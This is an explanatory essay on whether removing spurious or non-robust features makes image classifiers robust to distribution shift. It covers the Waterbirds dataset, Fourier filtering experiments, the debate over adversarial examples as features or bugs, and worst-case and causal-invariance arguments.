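# Removing features to make deep learning robust to distribution shift: the argument, the methods and the objections

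## The argument and the terms it uses

Deep neural networks learn to classify from labelled examples, and they often lose accuracy when used on data that differ from their training data. A common explanation is that they rely on patterns that predict the label in the training data but not in the new data. Some researchers conclude that engineers should make networks ignore such patterns. Their methods range from blurring photographs before training to editing the numbers inside a trained network.

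Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and almost every waterbird in its training photographs has water behind it. The network can then get most photographs right from the background alone, and it is likely to label a gull in a forest as a landbird. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained a classifier on such photographs. It labelled 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% of the kind of image it got wrong most often.

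The water behind the bird is a feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, such as how blue the lower half of the picture is or how hooked the bill is. A feature is useful when that number correlates with the label. The condition is E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero, where E is the average over the data, the label y is +1 or −1, and the feature f is scaled to mean zero and variance one. The definition doesn't require that a person could notice the feature or would accept it as a reason. "Cue" is an everyday word for the same thing.

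Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). It adjusts the network h to minimize the average loss on n training examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the loss ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the label. The formula does not distinguish features of the bird, such as its bill, from features of the background, such as a lake.

An environment (many papers say "domain") is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one camera. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data in use. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) writes it as P(X, Y | E = e_s) ≠ P(X, Y | E = e_t), meaning that the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y differs between the source environment e_s and the target environment e_t. A core feature is one whose relation to the label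 holds in every environment of interest, as the shape of a bird's bill presumably does. A spurious feature is one whose relation to the label holds in the training data but changes in some environment of interest. Whether a feature is core or spurious therefore depends on which environments are of interest. For a camera that will only ever record one lake shore, the background could be as dependable as the bill.

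*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two environments, which are sets of pictures from different countries. Cows stand in green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from the other. The link between pasture and cows is strong in both, but the difference in its strength shows that it is spurious.

Invariance means staying the same across such changes, and researchers apply the word to both representations and predictions. Arjovsky and colleagues apply it to a representation, the vector of internal activations from which a network computes its output. They call a representation invariant if the same final classifier is the best possible on top of it in every environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) observes that, for cows and camels, a representation might meet that condition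 by dropping the background colour. Other researchers mean that the prediction stays the same when the cue changes, so that a classifier still labels a gull a waterbird after someone pastes it onto a forest. Invariance alone does not make a classifier useful, since one that answers "landbird" to every photograph never changes its prediction with the background.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs in Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, which supplies a pixel-by-pixel outline of each bird, and pasting them onto scenes from the Places dataset. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The backgrounds are either water (ocean or natural lakes) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water backgrounds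 and 95% of the landbirds have land backgrounds.

Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. For the training set, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) lists 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The test set has 5,794 images, according to *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022), and each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

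Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. Average accuracy can almost completely hide failure on one group. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images, half of the test images, and none of the waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues also weight their test average by the group sizes in the training data, so a model could misclassify every waterbird on land and its average would fall by little more than one percentage point.

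The worst-group score for ordinary training varies a lot with the training setup. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% by training a ResNet-50, a standard image network, until it fitted the training set perfectly. They got 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and 6.7% when they stopped training early. Roder and Schweighofer got 74.9% with the same architecture, and 33.4% after deleting the two small groups from the training set. A claim that a method adds twenty points should therefore state its baseline. The test is still useful for larger and newer models. Roder and Schweighofer also tested Qwen3-VL, an openly available vision-language model, without further training. It scored 70.6% on its worst group, although the prompt told it to ignore the background. Its average was only 86.5%, so part of that shortfall may come from general difficulty telling the birds apart.

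Removal methods have advantages on Waterbirds that they rarely have on real datasets. The experimenters chose the spurious cue and know where it lies in every image. They also have a validation set with balanced backgrounds for tuning, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would probably be harder and noisier without one.

### Frequencies in an image

Some of the cues in dispute are patterns too fine to notice, and researchers isolate them with a Fourier transform. The transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own spacing, direction, position and strength. Widely spaced stripes, called low frequencies, carry gradual changes, such as a pale sky shading into dark water. Rapid changes from pixel to pixel, such as the edge of a wing, the grain of the feathers or camera noise, are carried by narrow stripes, called high frequencies. The inverse transform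 adds the waves together to recover the original image.

A filter deletes some of an image's component waves before the inverse transform turns them back into a picture. The low-pass filter of bandwidth B defined by Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* arranges the components with the lowest frequency in the centre and sets everything outside a central square of width B to zero. A high-pass filter does the same with the highest frequency in the centre. Low-pass filtering blurs a picture and, at extreme settings, leaves a few blobs of colour. High-pass filtering leaves traces so faint that Yin and colleagues had to rescale the pixel values to make them visible. Natural images have most of their strength in the low frequencies, so a mild low-pass filter is hard to detect by eye. In *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do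 For Model Robustness?* (2020), filtered images of 224 by 224 pixels look the same as the originals at a glance.

### The argument in five premises

The case for removal runs as follows.

1. A network trained by ERM uses any cue that predicts the label in its training data.
2. Some of those cues stop predicting the label after a distribution shift.
3. Reliance on those cues causes the failures that follow the shift.
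4. Engineers can identify the cues and remove them.
5. The cues that remain suffice for the task.

Therefore, a robust model requires the removal of the unstable cues.

Premise 1 nearly follows from the ERM formula. Ilyas and colleagues point out that usefulness is the only property of a feature that affects the training loss, and Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, write that ERM fits the correlations in the training data "indiscriminately". Experiments with filtered and deliberately mislabelled images support the premise. The argument does not need the word "any", though, because it requires only that networks use many cues nobody intended.

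Text provides a clear example of the second premise. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In MultiNLI, a large dataset, words such as "never" and "nobody" tend to appear in contradictions, an accident of how crowd workers produced the examples. But as Zhou and colleagues note, "Don't worry" and "Be calm" mean the same thing, though only the first contains a negation. The correlation could be absent in sentences from writers with other habits, even though the task would be the same.

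Premise 3 is a causal claim, which is easy to overlook. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) cites a 40–45% fall in accuracy when object detectors trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, are tested on ObjectNet, a set of pictures of household objects. ObjectNet shows objects at unusual viewpoints and rotations as well as in new surroundings, so we can't conclude from the fall alone that the background caused it. That inference is much safer in Waterbirds, where the experimenters changed only the pairing of bird and background.

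Premise 4 contains two claims, that engineers can identify a cue and that they can remove it. They might identify it from their own knowledge, as with the outlines of the birds, or by comparing environments, as with the pastures in two countries. They might remove it from the input, from the training data or from inside the network. Concept erasure, one way to remove a cue from inside the network, edits a representation so that no classifier of a given kind can recover a chosen concept, such as "water", from it.

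Arjovsky and colleagues state premise 5 as a belief that all cows have features by which we can recognise them, whatever the surroundings. This is plausible for a sharp photograph of a cow, but less so for a distant or blurred one.

Even if all five premises hold, they establish only that removal would work. The claim that robustness requires removal needs a further argument. Arjovsky and colleagues give one for a simple linear case, where a cue can vary without limit, so any weight on it leads to unlimited error in some environment.

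### Spurious, non-robust and high-frequency

Discussions of robustness often conflate spuriousness, non-robustness and high frequency. Spuriousness, as above, concerns what happens between environments. A cue is non-robust, in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, if it predicts the label but a small, deliberately chosen change to the input can reverse it. Formally, they multiply the label y by the feature's value f, take the worst case over a set of permitted changes δ, and average it over the data: E[inf_δ y·f(x + δ)]. A useful feature is robust if this average is above zero and non-robust otherwise. A typical limit on δ lets each pixel change by up to 4/255 of the brightness range. A high-frequency cue is one that lies in the rapid pixel-to-pixel changes of an image, whatever its relation to the label.

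A spurious feature can still be robust. The water in Waterbirds is spurious, but a small change to the pixels does not easily turn a lake into a forest, and much of the cue, the broad patch of blue or grey, would survive heavy blurring. Moayeri and colleagues examined twenty networks that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on inputs that an algorithm has altered, within a set limit, to raise the model's error. Engineers use this training to suppress non-robust features, but these networks depended on backgrounds more than ordinarily trained ones did.

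Their explanation comes from a linear model. If the model uses only core features, an attacker whose total perturbation is limited can concentrate it all on them. Putting some weight on spurious features forces the attacker to spread the perturbation. When the limit applies to each feature separately, the perturbations increase reliance on spurious features only if those features are larger in scale than the core ones. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, find the opposite effect under a per-feature limit. In their simplified model, with synthetic data and a moderately biased training set, the perturbations reduce reliance on the spurious feature.

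A non-robust cue can also be dependable under some shifts. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained networks only on the non-robust features of five medical image datasets, then tested them on images altered by noise, blur, contrast changes and JPEG compression. The network stayed accurate on PneumoniaMNIST, which contains chest X-rays, but accuracy fell to barely above chance on the other four datasets. These shifts were artificial, and it is still unknown whether the pneumonia cue would hold at another hospital.

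Non-robust cues are also not always high-frequency. Yin and colleagues argue that deleting the high frequencies does not make a network robust, because an attacker who searches the low ones will find errors there too. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) found that attacks on ordinarily trained networks lean towards high frequencies on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images. On ImageNet, the attacks lie in the low to middle range.

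A high-frequency cue can be core. The fine streaks on a song sparrow's breast help birdwatchers identify it against any background, but a low-pass filter would remove them from a small photograph. Blurring, adversarial training and changing the background therefore remove different cues, and success with one is weak evidence that the others will work.

### Two positions and three questions

Supporters of removal accept the argument's conclusion. Arjovsky and colleagues write that a varying correlation, like the one between cows and pasture, "should be discarded in order to generalize to new environments". A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab calls removal "the first instinct", but then gives reasons to distrust it. Supporters of retention would keep the cues in the network and change how they are used, for example by retraining only the last layer to give them less weight.

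The two sides disagree on three questions. The first is whether the blamed cues cause the failures at all, which is premise 3. The second is what is lost by removing them, and whether enough is left for the task. The third is whether anyone can identify the right cues to remove before seeing which ones fail under the shift.

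## Evidence that models use cues people do not notice

The first premise of the argument for removal is that a network trained by ERM uses any cue that predicts the label. Some of these cues are easy to see, such as a lake behind a gull, but networks also use patterns that people overlook or cannot see at all. The main experiments showing this date from 2017 to 2019. They used convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, which pass small grids of weights called kernels over the picture.

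### Images with altered statistics

By 2017, researchers knew that image networks could classify new photographs very accurately but still change their answers after alterations too small for a person to notice. Inputs altered in this way to cause errors are called adversarial examples. Such errors are hard to explain if a network has learned what a ship or a frog is. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, suggested that networks often don't learn such concepts. A dataset's training and test images share many superficial statistics, so a network could do well on both by learning those statistics without any concept of the object.

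To test this, Jo and Bengio used Fourier filters to make images that look much the same to a person but have different statistics. One filter was low-pass, with a circular mask. The other used a random mask that deleted each wave with a probability of 10%. They drew this mask once and applied it to the whole dataset, so all the images lost the same waves. They tuned both filters so that the objects stayed easy to recognise, but they judged this by eye and did not test it on people.

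They filtered CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed digits, then trained networks on each version and tested every network on all the versions. These are the percentages of CIFAR-10 test images that a 200-layer network got wrong:

| Training images | Unfiltered test images | Low-pass test images | Randomly filtered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Low-pass | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
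| Randomly filtered | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% |

A network trained on ordinary images made more than four times as many errors when high frequencies were removed from the test images. The filtered images still contained almost everything the task requires, since a network trained on such images got only 7.07% of them wrong. The first network's extra errors therefore came from what it had learned, not from missing information. The largest gap for any one network was 28 percentage points. On SVHN the gaps were at most 8 points, and a 92-layer network gave similar results on both datasets.

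Jo and Bengio acknowledge that their filters leave visible artefacts. This weakens the experiment, since a network might fail because it was not trained on images with those artefacts, rather than because it relied on the frequencies that were removed. Training on all three versions of the images closed most of the gap. Jo and Bengio doubt that this taught the network any concepts, and suspect that some other alteration would open a new gap.

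### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues formalized the idea by measuring the usefulness of a feature f as the average of y·f(x). A useful feature is non-robust if the worst permitted change to each input reduces that average to zero or makes it negative.

Suppose every waterbird photograph contained a faint checkerboard, with pixels alternately brighter and darker by 1/255 of the brightness range, and every landbird photograph contained the reverse pattern. Let f measure the checkerboard, scaled to equal the label y, which is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. Then y·f(x) is 1 for every image, so the feature is perfectly useful. An attacker who may change each pixel by 4/255 can shift f by four units in the wrong direction, so the worst-case value of y·f(x) is 1 − 4 = −3. A person would probably not notice the checkerboard or the attack.

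A classifier in this framework multiplies each feature by a weight w_f, sums the results, adds a constant b, and outputs the sign of the total. The simplest training loss is −E[y·(b + Σ w_f·f(x))], which expands to −b·E[y] − Σ w_f·E[y·f(x)]. A feature affects the loss only through its usefulness, E[y·f(x)], so putting weight on the checkerboard lowers the loss exactly as much as putting the same weight on an equally predictive measure of the bill.

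Adversarial training instead minimises E[max_δ ℓ(h(x + δ), y)], so the checkerboard's worst-case value of −3 counts against using it. Real networks have more complicated losses than this sum, but ordinary training still computes them on unaltered inputs, so it does not penalise a feature for being easy to reverse.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The algebra shows what training would do with invisible features if real datasets contained them. To test whether they do, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which, as far as possible, only non-robust features predicted the correct answer. They also built a "robustified" dataset with the opposite aim.

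1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. They chose a target class for each training image. In the random version, this was any of the ten classes with equal probability. In the deterministic version it was always the next class on the list, so the target for every dog was "frog".
3. They altered the image in 100 small steps, each of which made the classifier more confident of the target. The total change could not exceed a Euclidean length of 0.5, which comes to about two of the 255 brightness levels per pixel value if spread evenly.
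4. They gave the altered image its target as a label. To a person, the result is a picture of a dog with the label "frog".
5. They trained a new network on these images and labels, and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

A person who learned the labels from what they could see in these pictures would do very badly on the test images. The new network nevertheless classified 63.3% of them correctly after training on the random version and 43.7% after training on the deterministic one, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% for normal training.

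The deterministic result is stronger evidence than the random one, although its accuracy is lower. In the random version, the visible features don't help predict the training labels, so the network has little to learn from except the invisible alterations. In the deterministic version, the visible features predict the labels very well, because everything that looks like a dog is labeled "frog". A network that relied on them would call real dogs frogs and get almost every test image wrong. The new network gave the shifted label for 16.2% of test images and the true one for 43.7%, so it had learned largely from the invisible alterations even though an obvious cue was available.

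In a control, Ilyas and colleagues adversarially trained the classifier from step 1, so it should have relied much less on non-robust features. A network trained on the resulting deterministic dataset gave the true label for only 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%. One would expect this result if the alterations in the main experiment had carried real non-robust features of the target classes.

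Whether a network relies more on invisible or visible cues depends on the attack used to alter the training images. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) repeated the deterministic experiment with a larger limit on the total change to each image. The new network gave the true label, which reflects the invisible cues, for 33.2% of images, and the shifted label, which reflects the visible ones, for 27.3%. When the attack instead had a limit of 8/255 on each pixel value, the network gave the true label for 23.7% and the shifted label for 40.4%. Both scores for the true label are well above chance, but the experiment does not show that networks generally rely more on invisible cues.

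### Cues in the high frequencies

The alterations in the relabelled datasets came from an attack, but photographs may contain comparable cues without any tampering. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered images. With only the highest frequencies left, the pictures look almost blank, yet a network could name the right class about 50% of the time. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would succeed about 0.1% of the time. When a low-pass filter reduced each picture to a few blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%. An ordinary network of the kind they used scores about 76% on unfiltered images.

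Both kinds of cue therefore exist in natural photographs and are enough to classify a good share of them. But these networks had nothing else to learn from, so the experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary network uses the high frequencies when the object's shape is also available.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied ordinary networks more directly by splitting each image x into a low-frequency part x_l and a high-frequency part x_h. They assumed that people see only x_l, while a network can use both. People assign the labels, so the label depends on x_l alone. But if x_h happens to correlate with the label across the dataset, a network can use it to reduce its loss. This differs from memorising individual images because the correlation also holds in the test set.

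This limits how robust a network can be. If deleting the high frequencies from an image x changes the predicted class, a network that classifies x correctly must misclassify the low-frequency version x_l, which to a person shows the same object. An attacker allowed to make any change up to some size ε larger than the distance between x and x_l can then succeed by deleting the high frequencies, so the network cannot be both accurate and robust on x.

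Wang and colleagues show eight images from the CIFAR-10 test set for which a network classified the original and its high-frequency part correctly but got the low-frequency part wrong, even though the low-frequency part often looks almost identical to the original. They chose these eight to illustrate the effect, so the examples don't show how common it is. They found far fewer such cases when they split images using singular value decomposition, which is often used to remove noise. They take this as a sign that the network uses something more specific than noise.

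In their other tests, high frequencies played a smaller role than the eight pictures suggest. Networks trained only on the low-frequency parts of CIFAR-10 images classified between 62% and 77% of normal test images correctly, depending on where the frequencies were split. Networks trained only on the high-frequency parts classified between 9% and 20% correctly, when guessing gives 10%. These low scores are compatible with the 50% that Yin and colleagues found, because Yin and colleagues filtered the test images as well. The CIFAR-10 test images still contained low frequencies, which the networks had not seen in training and had not been trained to ignore. A classifier built on high frequencies alone therefore does not work on normal pictures, but an ordinary network could still use them as a supplement.

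Wang and colleagues think that a network learns low-frequency patterns first, because these reduce the loss fastest, and then picks up high-frequency ones to gain further accuracy. After one pass through the training data, their network could already classify about 40% of the most heavily blurred training images. A network trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, learned almost nothing from images blurred that much.

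They also tried to make a trained network less sensitive to high frequencies by smoothing its first-layer kernels, blending each weight with its neighbours. Under an attack that could change each pixel value by at most about 8/255, the strongest smoothing raised accuracy from 0.3% to 8.6%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 85.6% to 63.1%. The improvement under attack fits the hypothesis, but the network still misclassified more than 90% of the attacked images, so high-frequency cues are unlikely to explain most of its vulnerability.

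The same pattern appeared in object detection, the task of locating and naming the objects in a scene. A detector's mean average precision, its score on this task, fell from 35.6% to 27.5% when the images were filtered to keep only low frequencies. Some of that loss is reasonable, because small objects also become hard for people to see. Surprisingly, in 1,684 of the 5,000 images the detector did better on some objects after the filtering, for no reason that Wang and colleagues could see. Almost any alteration would help on a few objects by chance, and they give no comparison to show how many to expect.

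### The exchange in Distill

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published several comments on the relabelled datasets, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses*. The broadest comment treated non-robust features as a special case of what researchers on distribution shift already accepted, that models fail under shift largely because they rely on superficial correlations that the shift breaks. On this view, an adversarial example is the worst case because the attacker chooses the shift to break those correlations. The commentators cited the ImageNet networks trained on nearly blank images as separate evidence, obtained without an attacker.

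This comment supports the diagnosis made by those who favor removing features, but it doesn't recommend removal. The commentators wanted harder and more varied test sets, and less focus on tiny, deliberately chosen perturbations. One of their reasons was that adversarial training may only replace one set of superficial cues with another, leaving the network less robust to other kinds of change.

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that a network should withstand a much wider range of changes. They welcomed the high-frequency result as another example of a model learning from something people find meaningless. They disagreed slightly about how familiar the diagnosis was, writing that most researchers had regarded sensitivity to noise as a defect that better models would lose. If the sensitivity comes from features that help on ordinary test data, a model could become more accurate and stay just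 as fragile. Their original paper had ended closer to the case for removing features. It concluded that to make models robust and interpretable, engineers must build human priors into training, meaning human assumptions about which features should count.

### Leakage of visible features

Other comments questioned the experiment itself. The small alterations might have carried faint traces of robust, visible features, from which the new network could learn. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. After the images are randomly relabelled, the feature has no correlation with the new labels. But if the attack shifts the feature by 0.1 towards each image's new label, the two become weakly correlated, even though the shift is far too small to turn a cat into a dog. A network could learn this weak correlation and use it to classify ordinary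 photographs, where the feature is strong.

Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage*. He took ten features from a robust linear classifier, simple enough that he could verify their robustness by calculation, and trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled data using only those ten. After training on the random version, it scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, so visible features had leaked in. The CIFAR-10 network scored 63.3%, not the 88% Goh uses for comparison, which matches the result for the reduced ImageNet. Leakage could therefore account for a larger share than his comparison implies, and the share could be larger still because more complex robust features might pick up more of the signal.

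On the deterministic version, the same classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing. In that version the visible features point to the wrong class, and a small alteration cannot reverse them. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in that experiment. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) reports a similar check on universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network when added to many different images. Some leakage occurred there too, but not enough to explain all of the signal. The objection therefore weakens the 63.3% result considerably but does not refute the 43.7% result.

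### Adversarial examples that contain no feature

Nakkiran raised a different difficulty by constructing adversarial examples to fool one network while requiring that ten others, trained in the same way from different random starting points, still classify the image correctly. He minimised L(f, x, t) + E_i[L(f_i, x, y)], where f is the network under attack, t the target class, f_i the other networks and y the true class. The attack worked on f more than 98% of the time, but it pushed a newly trained network to the same target in under 2% of cases. Ordinary attacks of the same size carried over to a new network in 52% or 83% of cases, depending on how he limited the change to the image.

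He then repeated the deterministic relabelling with these examples. The new network gave the true label for less than 3% of test images and the shifted label for more than 70%. The alterations contained nothing useful to learn. Nakkiran calls such examples bugs, meaning quirks of a particular network that correspond to no pattern in the data.

A network can become fragile even when the data contain no fragile cue. Nakkiran generated images that were either almost entirely black (−1) or white (+1), added a little pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple classifier for this task withstands changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But a network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 to each pixel. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became fragile as it memorised the wrong labels.

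He also objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty. Given any robust feature, one can construct a fragile function that agrees with it on all the data, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition. In reply to a related example by Goh, Engstrom and colleagues concede that their formulas admit useful features made by adding a fragile but useless part to a robust one. They answer that such features do not explain the result of the deterministic experiment. If they did, an attack would reverse only the useless part, and the new network would associate the robust part with the wrong class and fail on ordinary photographs. The network did not fail, so the experiment supports a stronger claim than the definition expresses.

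Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to deny that bugs exist. They claimed that some adversarial examples exploit useful features, and that fixing bugs won't eliminate those examples. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced both the relabelling results and Nakkiran's, then measured how often each kind of example occurs. They attacked one network and checked whether the outputs of four others, identical except for their random starting points, also changed. They counted an example as a bug if the other networks' outputs hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the successful weak attacks produced bugs, while stronger attacks mostly manipulated features that the networks shared.

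The two kinds of adversarial example also responded differently to the small rotations, crops and colour changes that the network had met in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label about 95% of the time, whereas about 86% of those built by Nakkiran's method returned to the correct class. This fits the idea that the first kind contains a pattern the network has learned to recognise, while the second mostly exploits an accidental flaw in the network. An engineer could therefore remove every cue that people do not notice and still have a network open to attack, so vulnerability to attack is a poor measure of how much a network relies on such cues.

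The cues may also be useful only for a particular kind of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built image sets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, using a different procedure from the relabelling one. They trained networks on these sets without labels, for example by having them fill in hidden patches, and then trained a simple classifier on the resulting representations. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, non-robust features gave 64.5% of the accuracy of normal images under ordinary labelled training, but only 7.4% under contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise two altered copies of the same picture. Robust features gave 88.0% and 77.5% respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to the training method. This does not refute the first premise, which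 concerns ERM on labelled data, where the features do work. But it counts against the idea that invisible patterns describe a frog as well as its shape does.

### From use to failure under natural shift

The deterministic dataset is the best evidence that networks use cues people cannot see, because leakage works against its result and bugs cannot produce it. The work on frequencies shows that photographs contain such cues without an attacker's help. None of this establishes the third premise, that these cues cause the failures that follow a natural shift, such as a move to another camera or hospital. Jo and Bengio chose their filters, and an attacker chooses the perturbation, but a new camera may not reverse a cue that someone can reverse on purpose.

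The invisible cues remained largely predictive under a small distribution shift in a test that Ilyas and colleagues ran only as a check on their method. They used CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of test images for the same ten classes, on which networks usually do somewhat worse than on the original test set. The network trained on the deterministic dataset scored 44% on the new images, compared with 43.7% on the old ones. The network trained on the random dataset fell from 63.3% to 55%. Both did better than the usual relation between scores on the two test sets would predict.

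## The case that a robust predictor must ignore unstable cues

A cue that may fail after a shift can still be worth using, because it can be right more often than the alternatives. The theoretical case for removing such cues therefore relies on worst-case reasoning. Arjovsky and colleagues evaluate a predictor f by max_e R^e(f), where R^e(f) is the average loss in environment e and the maximum is taken over all environments of interest. By this standard, the harm a cue does in one environment outweighs its benefit in any number of others.

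### Shape, colour and the worst case

Suppose a network must sort images into two equally common classes, and each image has one shape and one colour. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of images in every environment. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of training images and in an unknown fraction p of later images. Within each class, whether shape agrees with the label is independent of whether colour does.

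The choice of rule matters only when shape and colour point to different classes. In training, colour is right and shape wrong in 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5% of images, while shape is right and colour wrong in 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5%. Colour is right in three quarters of these conflicts, so the most accurate rule always follows colour and scores 90%. If the relationship between colour and class later reverses, so that p is 10%, that rule scores 10%, while a rule that follows shape alone still scores 75%.

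If p can take any value, no rule can guarantee more than 75% accuracy. At p = 50%, colour carries no information about the label, so no rule can beat using shape alone, which is equally accurate at every other p. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result for a label and a cue that are correlated although neither causes the other. If the correlation can change arbitrarily, label and cue are unrelated in one of the possible environments. The best predictor for that environment ignores the cue, and its error is the same in all the others. Every other predictor does at least as badly in that environment, so none has a better worst case.

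The error can be far larger when the label is a number. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ influences Y and Y influences X₂. Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. With σ² = 10, the best prediction of Y is (1/11)·X₁ + (10/11)·X₂. Its mean squared error is about 0.9, compared with 10 for X₁ alone, so ordinary training strongly favors using X₂. But if something sets X₂ to a million regardless of Y, the prediction is off by about 909,000. Only a predictor that puts no weight on X₂ has bounded error across all such changes. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) draw the same conclusion in *Weighted Risk Invariance* for any spurious feature whose relation to the label can change greatly.

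### The range of shifts

These results assume that the cue can change almost without limit. If colour's agreement with the label can vary only between 80% and 95%, the rule that follows colour beats shape in every environment, by 5 to 20 percentage points, and removing colour would lower even the worst-case accuracy. Shape has the better worst case only if colour's agreement might fall below 75%, which is shape's own accuracy. An engineer can't tell from the 90% agreement in the training data whether to expect that.

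Expected accuracy is also a reasonable standard, alongside worst-case accuracy. If colour's accuracy either stays at 90% or reverses to 10%, the rule that follows colour has higher expected accuracy than the rule that ignores it as long as the chance of a reversal is below about 19%. Someone building a photo album might accept that risk, but a hospital probably would not.

Zhou and colleagues warn that a very broad set of possible distributions leads to conservative training that emphasises implausible worst cases. Statisticians have adapted the argument to shifts of limited size. Anchor regression, a method for linear prediction, uses an observed variable, the anchor, that accounts for some of the differences between environments. It adds a penalty to the squared error when the anchor is correlated with the prediction errors. *Anchor regression* (2018) proves that minimising this sum also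 minimises the worst-case error over shifts up to a given strength. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) calls this relation an exact duality, in which the weight on the penalty equals the strength of the shift.

With a weight of zero, the method is ordinary least squares. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) points out that ordinary regression therefore already protects against some limited shifts. As the weight grows, the solution approaches the causal coefficients, provided that the data identify them, but it predicts worse on data that have shifted little or not at all. In this model, relying entirely on causes is right only for shifts of unlimited strength, and smaller shifts call for a solution between ordinary least squares and the causal coefficients.

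### Why the causes of a label are stable

If some cues can change without limit, an engineer needs to know which ones cannot. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) writes the label as Y = g(X_S, ε), where X_S are the label's direct causes and ε is noise that is independent of them and has the same distribution in every environment. An intervention on any variable other than Y changes how that variable is generated but does not change this equation, so the distribution of Y given its direct causes stays the same.

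Smoking, for example, causes lung cancer, and lung cancer causes coughing. A campaign against smoking changes how many people smoke, but the risk for someone who smokes a given amount stays roughly the same. A new cough medicine can break the link between coughing and cancer, even if coughing used to predict cancer better than smoking did. Predictions based on only some of the causes may also be unstable, because a change in a missing cause can alter how the label depends on the others.

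Peters and colleagues reverse this reasoning to find the causes. One version of their method, invariant causal prediction, has three steps.

1. For every subset of the variables, fit one linear regression of the label on that subset, using the data from all environments.
2. Test whether the prediction errors have the same mean and variance in each environment, and reject the subset if they do not.
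3. Keep only the variables that belong to every surviving subset.

If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset with probability at most α, the method selects only direct causes with probability at least 1 − α. The true set of direct causes passes its test with at least that probability. When it does, every selected variable is a direct cause, because the method selects only variables common to all the subsets that pass.

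Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data from gene-knockout experiments, in which biologists disable one gene and measure the activity of others. The activity of a gene called YMR321C varied more in the knockout data than in ordinary data, so the test rejected the empty subset. After conditioning on the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the test kept YPL273W as a plausible cause.

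The guarantee covers false causes, but the method can still miss real ones. With a single environment, the empty subset is not ruled out, so the method identifies no causes. In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues, it rejected most of the direct causes. It also takes a lot of computation, since 30 variables have more than a billion subsets, and it only works with variables that could plausibly be causes, unlike single pixels.

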